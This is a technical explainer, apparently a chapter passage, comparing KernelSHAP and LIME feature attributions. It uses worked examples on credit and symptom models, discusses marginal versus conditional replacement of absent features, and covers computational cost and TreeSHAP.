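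The regression also produces a weighted average of these differences. At the best fit under the constraint, the weighted errors on coalitions that contain i must have the same sum as the weighted errors on coalitions that contain j. Coalitions that contain both features appear in both sums, so they cancel. The remaining coalitions form pairs, S with i added and S with j added, where S contains neither feature. Each pair gets the kernel's weight for a coalition of |S| + 1 features.

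The two averages agree for every value function only if the kernel is proportional to (|z| − 1)! (M − |z| − 1)!. Lundberg and Lee's kernel is this expression multiplied by (M − 1)/M!, so both calculations give the same differences between the features' attributions. The constraint also fixes the sum of the attributions, so each attribution must be the same. While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee noticed that econometricians had already found an equivalent least-squares description of Shapley values.

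For a model with four features, the weights are 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25 for a coalition of one, 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125 for a coalition of two and 0.25 again for a coalition of three. LIME's weights for a four-column table at its documented default width follow a different pattern:

| Features that keep the instance's value (for LIME, its bin) | KernelSHAP weight | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact match | 1 |
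| 3 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0 | Exact match | 0.41 |

LIME gives a perturbed sample less weight the farther it is from the instance, whereas KernelSHAP's weights are symmetric, so a coalition that keeps only one of Alice's 16 values counts as much as one that keeps 15. Coalitions that keep half the values count least. Each coalition of eight has about 1/3,400 of the weight of a coalition of one, but there are 12,870 coalitions of eight, and together they have almost a quarter of the combined weight of the 16 coalitions of one.

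This pattern makes sense because the method averages over orders. A coalition of one shows what a feature does alone, and a coalition of 15 shows what the missing feature would add to all the others. In a random order, a given feature is as likely to come first as last. Closeness to the instance plays no part, so in that sense KernelSHAP is not a local approximation. Its attributions are local only because every coalition keeps values from the instance being explained.

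KernelSHAP's results equal the Shapley values only if it fits to all 2^M coalitions of the M features. With many features, it fits to a sample of them and returns an estimate. Covert and Lee note that the SHAP library allows a penalty in this fit, although Lundberg and Lee's theorem assumes there is none.

### The sickness score under both methods

LIME's regression for the sickness score is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose LIME uses the same four inputs as SHAP, samples them equally often and applies no penalty. It gives weight 1 to the patient's own combination, q to each combination with one symptom absent and q² to the combination with neither, where q lies between 0 and 1.

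| Fever | Cough | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 5 | q |
| No | Yes | 5 | q |
| No | No | 0 | q² |

The ratio of rows with a cough to rows without one, counted by weight, is 1 to q whether or not there is a fever. The fever's coefficient is therefore the weighted average score with a fever minus the weighted average without one:

with fever: (2 + 5q) / (1 + q)

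without fever: (5q + 0 × q²) / (q + q²) = 5 / (1 + q)

difference: (5q − 3) / (1 + q) = −3 + 8q / (1 + q)

The cough gets the same coefficient. The constant works out at 8/(1 + q)², so we can also check what the surrogate predicts for the patient, whose true score is 2:

| q | Coefficient of each symptom | Surrogate's score for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 4 |
| 0.64 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.1 |
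| 0.1 | −2.3 | 2.1 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching −3 | Approaching 2 |

With equal weights, LIME gives each symptom a coefficient of +1, the same as its SHAP value. As the kernel narrows, the coefficient falls, passes through zero at q = 0.6 and approaches −3. LIME's documented default width for a table with two columns corresponds to q = 0.64, close to the point where both symptoms seem not to matter.

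Both +1 and −3 are correct. If this patient lost either symptom, the score would rise from 2 to 5, so each symptom has a local effect of −3 when the other is present. But these two effects add up to −6, so they cannot account for the patient scoring 2 points more than a healthy person. SHAP divides those 2 points between the symptoms, and each gets 1 because they play identical roles.

We can write the score as 5 for a fever, plus 5 for a cough, minus 8 if both are present. The Shapley value gives each symptom 5 plus half of the −8 interaction, which makes +1. The LIME coefficient for each symptom is 5 − 8/(1 + q). At q = 1 it also includes half of the interaction, but as q approaches 0 each coefficient includes nearly the whole −8, so the interaction is counted almost twice. Without the interaction, the two methods would return the same numbers on these rows at any q above zero.

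Shapley values in general split interactions evenly. Sarpong and Commey outline Shapley's original proof, which breaks any value function into pieces that are each nonzero only when every member of some group is present. The proof divides each piece equally among the members of its group, then adds up each member's shares across pieces. This last step uses the additivity axiom, which Shapley used where Young later used consistency.

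The agreement at q = 1 holds only for two features. With more features, a regression that weights all coalitions equally gives the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. In the COVID-19 example, this regression gives the fever 0.070 instead of 0.072, and the three attributions add up to 0.875 instead of 0.88. A very wide kernel therefore does not make LIME equivalent to SHAP, even when both use the same rows.

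### Shares of a total are not advice

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes SHAP values as a set of answers to the question of why the model gave this output instead of its average output. The effect of changing a feature in the instance is only one of the contributions averaged into its SHAP value. In the sickness score, this effect is −3, and the +5 from the opposite order outweighs it.

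Readers who mistake a feature's SHAP value for the effect of a small change in that feature can draw the wrong conclusion about what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0, so someone with x = 1, whose output is 2, has a SHAP value of +2. That person might think a higher x would raise the output further, but the output peaks at x = 1, so any change lowers it. A line fitted close to x = 1 would have a slope near zero, which is more useful for deciding whether to change x.

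Splitting credit evenly also hides differences between features when a model consists mostly of interactions. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its inputs, where the inputs are independent and average zero. If any input is absent, the expected product is zero, so the whole output depends on all of them being present. Inputs of 10, 1 and 0.5 give an output of 5 and a SHAP value of about 1.67 each, although one input is 20 times as large as another. Kumar and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that Shapley values suit non-additive models. An equal division does little to show a lender which of Alice's features would change the decision, even if it is arguably fair when no feature has any effect alone.

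### Early evidence from people

Lundberg and Lee also tested their theory against human judgement. They asked participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to divide an output among its inputs. Thirty people were given the sickness score. Another 52 read a story about three men whose joint earnings depended on the highest number of questions any one of them answered correctly. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they earned $5.

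The Shapley values in the story are $3 for the best man, $2 for the second and nothing for the third. Each value is the average of what a man adds over all the orders in which the men could join. The best man adds $5 if he joins before the second, who then adds nothing. If the second joins before him, the second adds $4 and the best man adds only $1. Local effects would give $1 to the best man and nothing to the others, because the group would still have earned $4 without him.

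Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each group with the attributions from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. SHAP's attributions matched people's answers much more closely than those of the other two methods did. Lundberg and Lee treated this as support for the properties in Theorem 1, assuming that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model.

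The sickness score task cannot single out Shapley values, because any rule that treats the symptoms alike and gives shares adding up to 2 must give each symptom 1. The story is a better test because the men's shares are unequal. In both tasks, however, people had to share out a total, which favours a method built to do that over one that measures local effects.

Follow-up studies supported the same conclusion. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 participants saw a model in which fever and cough together raised a risk from 20 to 80, and divided the 60 points between the two symptoms. They could enter any numbers, and the most common answer was an equal split. Some participants gave more to the fever, which the decision tree checked first, and fewer gave more to the cough. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) added headache as a third symptom and collected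 twelve consensus answers, all of which matched the results of methods based on Shapley values.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, object to this kind of evidence in principle. They distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness, and say that Lundberg and Lee's paper is among those that mix the two. They argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. If a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd too and score poorly on a test of plausibility.

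The objection applies only partly to the 2017 study. Its participants knew the rule that produced the output, so they were not guessing how a black box worked. But they were giving opinions about how to share credit. A participant who gave each symptom +1 and one who gave each −3 could have understood the sickness score equally well. The study therefore supports SHAP as a match for how people divide a total in simple cases, but it is not evidence that SHAP's values describe a complex model more faithfully than LIME's.

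## What each method assumes about absent features

To compute the credit model's output for a coalition that contains Alice's loan amount but not her loan duration, an explainer still has to put some number of months in the duration column. It then fits a regression to that output without adjusting for how the number was chosen, so the attribution reflects any assumption behind the choice.

The simplest rule is to take every absent value from a fixed baseline, a single reference row. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices: all zeros, the population mean, a row from the training data, or a baseline suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

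Marginal replacement takes the absent values from background data, usually a sample of training rows, regardless of what Alice's own row contains, and averages the model's outputs over those rows. Conditional replacement draws values that are likely given the features that are present. If Alice wants an unusually large loan, and large loans tend to have long durations, conditional replacement mostly fills in long durations, while marginal replacement also fills in many short ones.

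KernelSHAP copies all the absent values of a perturbed sample from the same background row, which preserves the relationships among them. LIME draws each column separately, which breaks the relationships among all the columns. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two yes-or-no features are always equal, with half the rows (0, 0) and half (1, 1), and the model multiplies them. Its average output over whole rows is 0.5. Drawing the two columns separately lowers the average to 0.25, because both features are then 1 only a quarter of the time.

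### SHAP's chain of approximations

The definition of v(S) by Lundberg and Lee amounts to conditional replacement, which they simplified in two steps:

v(S) = E[f(x) | x_S]

≈ E[f(x_S, X_absent)], if the features are independent

≈ f(x_S, E[X_absent]), if the model is also linear

Calculating the model's expected output given the present features requires the distribution of the absent features for every possible set of present ones, which is hard to estimate. If the features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the absent ones, so drawing the absent features from their marginal distribution gives the same answer. KernelSHAP normally uses this marginal replacement without simplifying further.

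The third line replaces each absent feature with its average, so each coalition needs only one model evaluation. This can be badly inaccurate for a model with a cut-off. Suppose half of all loans run for 12 months and half for 36, and a model gives a 0.9 probability of refusal above 30 months and 0.1 below. Its average output is 0.5, but its output at the average duration of 24 months is 0.1. Lundberg and Lee equated LIME's way of removing features with this line. That fits LIME for images, which replaces a patch with the average of its neighbours, but not LIME for tables, which draws random values.

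### Two correlated features

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the rules differ. It returns its first input and ignores the second, so f = x1. Both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Both equal 1 for the instance being explained, so the prediction is 1. The base value is 0.

| Features present | Output with marginal replacement | Output with conditional replacement |
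|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two value functions differ only when x2 is present and x1 is absent. Marginal replacement draws x1 from all the background rows, where it averages 0. Conditional replacement draws it from cases in which x2 equals 1, and with a correlation of 0.8 the average of x1 in those cases is 0.8. Averaging over the two possible orders gives the conditional Shapley values:

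φ1 = (1 − 0)/2 + (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.6

φ2 = (0.8 − 0)/2 + (1 − 1)/2 = 0.4

For other inputs the formulas are φ1 = x1 − 0.4x2 and φ2 = 0.4x2. Marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0.

LIME without binning also attributes the prediction to x1 alone. Because the model is linear, the surrogate can reproduce it, with slopes of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, apart from slight shrinkage from the ridge penalty. The agreement with marginal SHAP is a coincidence of this instance, since LIME's slope would still be 1 if x1 were 2.

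The marginal answer is useful for learning what the model does with its inputs. Changing x2 doesn't change the output, so x2 gets zero. The conditional answer is useful for learning which features carry information about the output. Someone who sees only that x2 = 1 can predict an output of 0.8, so x2 gets a share. The marginal answer suits the lender's letter to Alice better, because a column the model never uses can't be a factor "actually considered or scored".

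Splitting the shared part evenly is a choice. Bucur's (2025) slides on causal Shapley values give three ways to divide the credit for a model that reads only one of two dependent features. In our example, x1 gets 1 if only direct effects count and 0.6 if the features share the indirect effect evenly. If all of the indirect effect goes to the unused feature as the root cause, x1 gets 0.2 and x2 gets 0.8. That last division makes sense only if x2 causes x1, which we can't determine from the model or the correlation.

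### The argument over dependent features

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) make the best case for conditional replacement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want a coalition's value to be the best guess at the prediction given only the present features, and the conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, marginal replacement is only an approximation, and a bad one for most real data, because features are rarely independent. They warn that KernelSHAP can give completely wrong answers when dependence is strong, even for a linear model.

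Aas and colleagues tested this on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. In one experiment, the model was a linear regression on three Gaussian features with equal pairwise correlations. KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but once the correlation exceeded 0.05, every conditional estimator in the comparison was more accurate.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that marginal replacement, which KernelSHAP supposedly uses as an approximation, is the right quantity, and that attempts to improve on it are a mistake. They distinguish an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Larger loans may have longer durations, but entering a larger amount doesn't change the duration column. The inputs cause the output, and we want to know the effect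 of setting some of them. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this effect is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" means that we set the values instead of merely observing them. For a model's inputs, it equals the average output under marginal replacement, so calculating it requires no theory of how loan amount and duration influence each other.

Their experiments used linear models, and they took each feature's correct attribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. In 1,000 runs with three Gaussian features and 1,000 with ten, marginal values were closer to this standard than conditional values. The same happened with smartphone motion data, where they repeatedly picked four of 561 features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three.

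Aas and colleagues disagree with Janzing and colleagues about whether an explanation should credit a feature for what it reveals about the other inputs. Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional Shapley values, while Janzing and colleagues measured it against a formula that, for a linear model, is the marginal Shapley value. Neither set of experiments can settle the disagreement, because each team showed that its preferred method better estimates its preferred quantity.

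Sundararajan and Najmi raise practical objections to conditional replacement. The obvious way to estimate a conditional expectation is to average the model's output over training rows that match the instance on the present features. With continuous features, the instance itself may be the only match. Every coalition with at least one feature then has the value f(x), so the first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives every feature the same attribution. One can accept near matches instead, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be. In a test on diabetes data, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only three of ten features, and the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

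Conditional attributions can also move in the opposite direction to the model's output. In another of their examples, f = 100x + y, and three combinations of (x, y) are equally common: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the instance (1, 0), the conditional Shapley value of y is about +16.1. If y rises to 1, the output goes up from 100 to 101, but the attribution of y drops to about −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so it is a sign of a high output even though raising y increases the output. Someone who used the conditional values to decide how to increase the output would therefore try to lower y. Marginal replacement gives y about −0.67 at (1, 0) and +0.33 at (1, 1), which agrees with the model.

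Sundararajan and Najmi argue that marginal replacement has its own symmetry problem. If a model adds two independent features and both equal 2, they get different attributions if their averages differ. Janzing and colleagues disagree that this is a fault, and they seem to be right. The attributions explain a departure from the average prediction, and the value further from its own average contributes more.

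### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tried both rules on two tasks and argued that neither rule is right in general.

For the first task, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time from the top. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much faster than following the conditional one. This result is nearly guaranteed, as their explanation implies, because in a linear model the marginal value is the change in output from setting a feature to its average. It still fairly illustrates that an applicant who acts on a conditional ranking may waste effort on a feature the model doesn't use.

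For the second task, finding genes, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by their average conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. Conditional attribution gives some credit to all the genes in a correlated group, which keeps the right one on a biologist's list for further experiments even when the lasso picked a different one.

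However, marginal values did about as well as conditional ones once Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the explainer.

Conditional values don't reveal causes in the data either. *cc-Shapley* (2026) finds that they can mislead even with two features, partly through collider bias, which arises when two unrelated causes share an effect. Once we know the effect, learning about one cause changes our estimate of the other. The paper proposes a correction, but it requires knowledge of the causal structure, which a user can't get from only a table of data and a model.

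Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave the index an attribution of zero, but conditional SHAP gave it a share, and adding it to the list of features reduced the importance of the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that a conditional attribution to an excluded sensitive feature could expose a model that relies on substitutes for it, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find substitutes. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor might conclude from such an attribution that the model uses a feature its developers had properly removed. The conditional share of 0.4 for x2 in our example doesn't show whether the model uses x2, so anyone who audits a model with conditional values also needs the marginal ones.

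### Rows that could not exist

The strongest reply to Janzing and colleagues concerns the rows on which marginal replacement runs the model. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* objects that splicing data points together produces unrealistic inputs. ("Data manifold" is a term for the region of the input space where real cases lie.)

KernelSHAP can create invalid inputs when it treats one-hot columns as separate features. One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature such as occupation into a set of yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is 1. If the instance is a clerk and absent features are filled in from a salesperson's row, a coalition that keeps the 1 in the clerk column but takes the other columns from the salesperson produces a person with two occupations. Keeping only the clerk's 0 in the sales column produces a person with none.

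When LIME draws each column separately, most perturbed samples can have either no category or several for the same feature. In the census data that Patel used, occupation takes up 15 columns. If all 15 occupations were equally common and LIME drew each column separately, only about 38 percent of perturbed samples would have exactly one occupation. About 36 percent would have none, and 26 percent would have two or more.

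Numerical features produce less obvious cases. In the Gaussian example, x1 and x2 differ by more than 1.9 in about 0.3 percent of real rows but in about 18 percent of LIME's samples, because LIME draws the two features separately.

A model is trained only on rows that occur, so its outputs elsewhere may be arbitrary. The next table shows how this affects attributions, extending an example from Janzing and colleagues in which two binary features are always equal and both values are equally common. Every model in the table returns 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). The models differ only on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur, so no test on real data could distinguish them. The attributions are for the instance (1, 1), whose prediction is 0.5 above the average.

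| Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Marginal SHAP: x1, x2 | Conditional SHAP: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 5 | −5 | 2.75, −2.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Marginal SHAP correctly shows that these are different functions. That might be useful to a developer, because the three models' outputs would differ greatly if a data-entry error produced the row (1, 0). The numbers in the last row are useless to an applicant, though, because they attribute 2.75 to x1 based on outputs that no applicant will ever receive. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that the first model uses only x1.

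Patel also notes that someone can exploit this reliance on unrealistic rows to make a biased model look harmless to both LIME and SHAP.

The easiest fix is to treat columns that belong together as one unit. Patel gave both explainers a 12-column table with occupation as a single column of category codes, and did the one-hot encoding inside the model. LIME then resampled the whole category, so every perturbed sample had exactly one occupation. Patel calls this a mitigation, not a solution, because LIME still draws the occupation independently of the other columns, so a sample might be a 19-year-old with an occupation that requires a decade of training.

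Features other than categories can also be grouped. Aas and colleagues propose adding up the Shapley values of features that depend on one another and reporting one number per group. In the Gaussian example, the group of x1 and x2 gets 1 under both marginal and conditional replacement. More generally, the two rules give the same attributions if each group enters and leaves coalitions as one unit and the groups are independent of one another. Under these conditions, every perturbed sample is also a plausible row. The drawback is that readers can't tell from the attribution which member of a group the model used. For Alice, a single number for loan amount and duration together may be too vague to act on.

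### Estimating conditional values

Conditional replacement requires an estimate of how the absent features are distributed given the present ones. Some estimators draw values for the absent features and average the model's outputs. Aas and colleagues tried this with a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data, a copula (which keeps each column's own distribution and models only the dependence), and real training rows weighted by their similarity to the instance on the present features. Weighting real rows worked very well when few features were present, but the parametric methods did better with more than about three, so Aas and colleagues also combined the approaches.

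Other estimators fit a regression that predicts the black-box model's output from the present features alone, instead of sampling values for the absent ones. The most accurate version fits a separate regression for each coalition, which means 16,382 regressions for 14 features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN for this. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, makes predictions for a new table without further training.

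Olsen and Christensen compared many estimators by the average squared gap between the model's prediction and each coalition's estimated value, where lower is better. The "independence" column refers to marginal replacement.

| Data set | Average correlation of continuous features | Independence | Best conditional estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (continuous features only) | 0.89 | 8.68 | 1.14 (TabPFN) |
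| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 (TabPFN) |
| Wine | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 (random forest) |

The conditional expectation is the best possible guess by this measure, so the table shows how far the marginal values are from the conditional ones, not whether they are wrong as marginal values. The gap is large on the abalone data, where the features are very strongly correlated.

The wine result shows the risk of choosing an unsuitable estimator. Separate TabPFN regressions scored between 0.129 and 0.145, hardly better than ignoring the dependence between features. The model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and Olsen and Christensen recommend a regression similar in kind to the model. This advice is hard to follow for a black box, because the user may not know what kind of model it is.

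*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) observes that nearly all work on conditional Shapley values gives only point estimates, without measuring their uncertainty. It provides a method for estimating the uncertainty of a feature's importance over a whole data set, but not for a single prediction.

The choice of software often determines whether an analyst gets marginal or conditional Shapley values. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the shap package mainly estimates marginal values, while the shapr package estimates conditional ones. Recent releases of TreeSHAP also use marginal replacement by default. The shapr package can return marginal values too, through an "independence" option that samples training rows (*shapr*, 2025). Two analysts could therefore both report correctly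 calculated "SHAP values" for Alice and disagree about whether her loan duration mattered.

### Choosing the background data

Marginal replacement still requires choosing background rows, and in the sickness-score example that choice changed every attribution. For a linear model, the background affects the attributions only through its feature averages, so in the Gaussian example x1's attribution is 1 minus the background average of x1.

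The number of background rows also affects the attributions. Patel used 40. With 40 random rows in the Gaussian example, the background average of x1 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the attribution of x1 might easily be 0.85 or 1.15 instead of 1. Rerunning KernelSHAP with the same background would not reveal this error, because every run would share it.

Explainers commonly reduce the number of model evaluations by summarizing the background with k-means, which replaces many rows with the centres of a few clusters. Patel avoided this because averaging several occupation codes can give a fraction that matches no occupation, and the encoding step would have represented it as a person with no occupation. Real rows don't have this problem, at least until the explainer combines values from different rows.

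Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to use a fixed baseline, a method they call Baseline Shapley, because it never credits a feature the model doesn't use and because the user can choose a baseline that suits the question. For an explanation meant to help a rejected applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares the characteristics the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get zero, and all the credit goes to features the applicant can change, such as education. When no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over random ones, which is marginal replacement.

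A baseline like this is suitable for advising a person but not for auditing the model. If the model had lowered Alice's score because of her age, comparing her only with someone of the same age would give age an attribution of zero.

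## What an explanation costs to compute

Model evaluations take up most of the computing time for an explanation, so counting them gives a good measure that doesn't depend on the computer. LIME evaluates the model once per perturbed sample, while KernelSHAP evaluates it once for every pairing of a coalition with a background row. Both methods then fit a regression, which takes little time.

In the census experiment by Patel, LIME used 5,000 perturbed samples per explanation. KernelSHAP used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, which required 60,000 evaluations, 12 times as many. A KernelSHAP explanation took about 2.5 seconds, so the random forest, whose settings Patel had chosen for speed, must have processed at least 24,000 rows a second. Even at that speed, explaining all 16,281 test rows under nine conditions with three repeats would have taken almost 13 days, so Patel explained 120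 of them.

The next table scales these counts up, first at 24,000 rows a second and then for a slow model that needs 10 milliseconds per row. All the times except Patel's 2.5 seconds are estimates that include only the model's running time.

| | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations per explanation | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| One explanation, fast model | 0.2 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 10,000 explanations, fast model | 35 minutes | 7 hours |
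| One explanation, slow model | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 explanations, slow model | 6 days | 69 days |

A lender could explain 10,000 refusals overnight with either method if it used the fast model, but with neither if it used the slow one. Patel did not try to equalize the amount of computation the two methods used, and an explanation that takes less computation may also be less repeatable.

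Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the time LIME takes to explain a prediction doesn't depend on the size of the training data. With 5,000 samples, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop of that time to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest. It took about ten minutes for Inception, an image-recognition network, though both times are now only of historical interest.

### Default settings

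Patel's 5,000 samples are LIME's documented default for tables. KernelSHAP evaluates the model once for each combination of a coalition and a background row. The shap package has long used 2M + 2,048 coalitions by default for M features, which would be 2,072 for Patel's 12 features and 2,080 for Alice's 16. The user supplies the background rows. With 100 of them, an explanation for Alice would take 208,000 evaluations, about 42 times LIME's default.

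Some default settings change the attributions rather than the computing time. According to Patel, KernelSHAP by default selects features by a statistical criterion before the final fit, which can set attributions to exactly zero and break local accuracy. Patel turned this selection off because 1,500 coalitions were plenty for a regression on 12 features.

### Why exact values need every coalition

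The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition of features, and changing any one value changes every attribution. A black-box model could return any output for a coalition that the explainer skips, so exact attributions for M features require evaluating all 2^M coalitions. Each extra feature doubles that number. For this reason, *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports exact values only for data sets with few features.

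The table shows the time per explanation with 40 background rows and the speed of Patel's forest:

| Features | Coalitions | Time for exact values |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 7 seconds |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 29 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 3 weeks |

Trying every coalition for Patel's small table would have taken less than three times as much computation as the sample of 1,500. This is infeasible with 30 features, but sampling can still work because most individual coalitions have very little influence. With 12 features, changing the output for one coalition of six by 0.1 changes each attribution by only about 0.00002.

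### Which models allow a shortcut

An algorithm that can read the model's parameters may not need to try every coalition. Complexity theorists study when such shortcuts exist. They consider an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

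Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, calculating Shapley values is as hard as calculating the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. One direction is easy, since the average output is the prediction minus the sum of the Shapley values. The other direction uses the fact that the Shapley formula weights coalitions only by size, so a feature's Shapley value depends only on the total value of all coalitions of each size, with and without that feature.

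These totals can be found without listing the coalitions. Suppose each of n features is present with probability p, independently of the others, and V_k is the total value of all coalitions of size k. The model's average output is then

A(p) = Σ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) V_k

where k runs from 0 to n. Calculating A(p) for n + 1 different probabilities gives n + 1 linear equations, which a computer can quickly solve for the n + 1 totals. With independent features, each A(p) is just the model's average output under altered feature probabilities.

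The average output of a linear regression is its output at the average input. For a decision tree, it is the sum of the leaf values, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. Both averages are quick to calculate, so exact Shapley values for these models are too. Computing exact Shapley values for logistic regression is #P-hard even with independent features, although the model only adds up weighted features and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. The curve makes the average output depend on how the sums are spread across all combinations of feature values. Explaining the log-odds avoids the problem because they are linear in the features, but the attributions then add up to log-odds instead of a probability.

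The 2020 paper used Lundberg and Lee's original conditional definition of v(S), under which the problem is much harder when features are dependent. Conditional values are hard to compute even for trivial classifiers under naive Bayes, where features depend on each other only through one shared variable.

Marginal values are easier to compute than conditional values for some models, which is a practical argument for marginal replacement. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared the two value functions on the same models and data. When the distribution is a finite set of data rows, exact marginal values take polynomial time for linear regressions, single decision trees and ensembles that add up or average their trees' outputs. Computing exact conditional values for these models is NP-hard.

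Marginal values are also hard to compute for ensembles whose trees vote on a class instead of adding up scores. For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues found that the problem is hard even with a single fixed baseline row. A follow-up paper, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025), found that exact calculation is efficient for binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, if the width of the layers is fixed. Limiting the number of layers is not enough. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on a network's exact Shapley values.

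All these hardness results concern the worst case as models grow. A neural network with 12 inputs has only 4,096 coalitions, so computing its exact Shapley values is practical if the network runs quickly.

### How TreeSHAP avoids running the model

TreeSHAP uses the fact that only a few features determine whether a row reaches a given leaf of a tree. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) compares a person aged 35, with a sugar reading of 60 and cholesterol of 200, with a background row where age is 60, sugar is 80 and cholesterol is 180. One leaf has the value 4, and a row reaches it if age is below 55, sugar is at least 75 and cholesterol is below 210.

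Only the person's age is below 55, and only the background row's sugar is high enough. Both cholesterol readings pass. A mixed row therefore reaches the leaf exactly when it takes its age from the person and its sugar from the background row. If age is added first, it raises the output by 4, and adding sugar then lowers it by 4. If sugar is added first, neither feature changes the output. Averaging over the two orders gives age +2, sugar −2 and cholesterol 0.

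The calculation is similarly short for every leaf. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of its terms' Shapley values, so adding the results over all leaves and trees and averaging over the background rows gives the exact marginal attribution. Features that aren't on the path to a leaf don't enter its calculation, so the number of coalitions doesn't explode even when a table has hundreds of columns.

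A different version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background rows. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the shares of training rows that took each. Sarpong and Commey report that its running time is proportional to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, that is about 230,000 steps. A prediction from this model takes 600 comparisons, so LIME's 5,000 evaluations take 3 million and Patel's KernelSHAP budget would take 36 million. The steps are not strictly comparable, but the difference in counts explains why SHAP goes from slower than LIME to faster when it has access to the trees.

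The path-dependent version pays for its speed with a flaw in its value function. Suppose a model returns 1 if two yes-or-no features both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. In 40 percent of the training rows both features are 1, in 40 percent both are 0, and the two mixed combinations make up 10 percent each. One tree computes this function by checking x1 first, and another by checking x2 first. For the instance (1, 1), the attributions are:

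| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree checks x1 first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree checks x2 first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal replacement, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two trees' path-dependent attributions differ because the stored count at a lower split covers only the training rows that reached it, while the count at the top split covers all of them. Since the trees always make the same predictions, this difference does not reflect the model's behaviour.

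### Current speeds for trees

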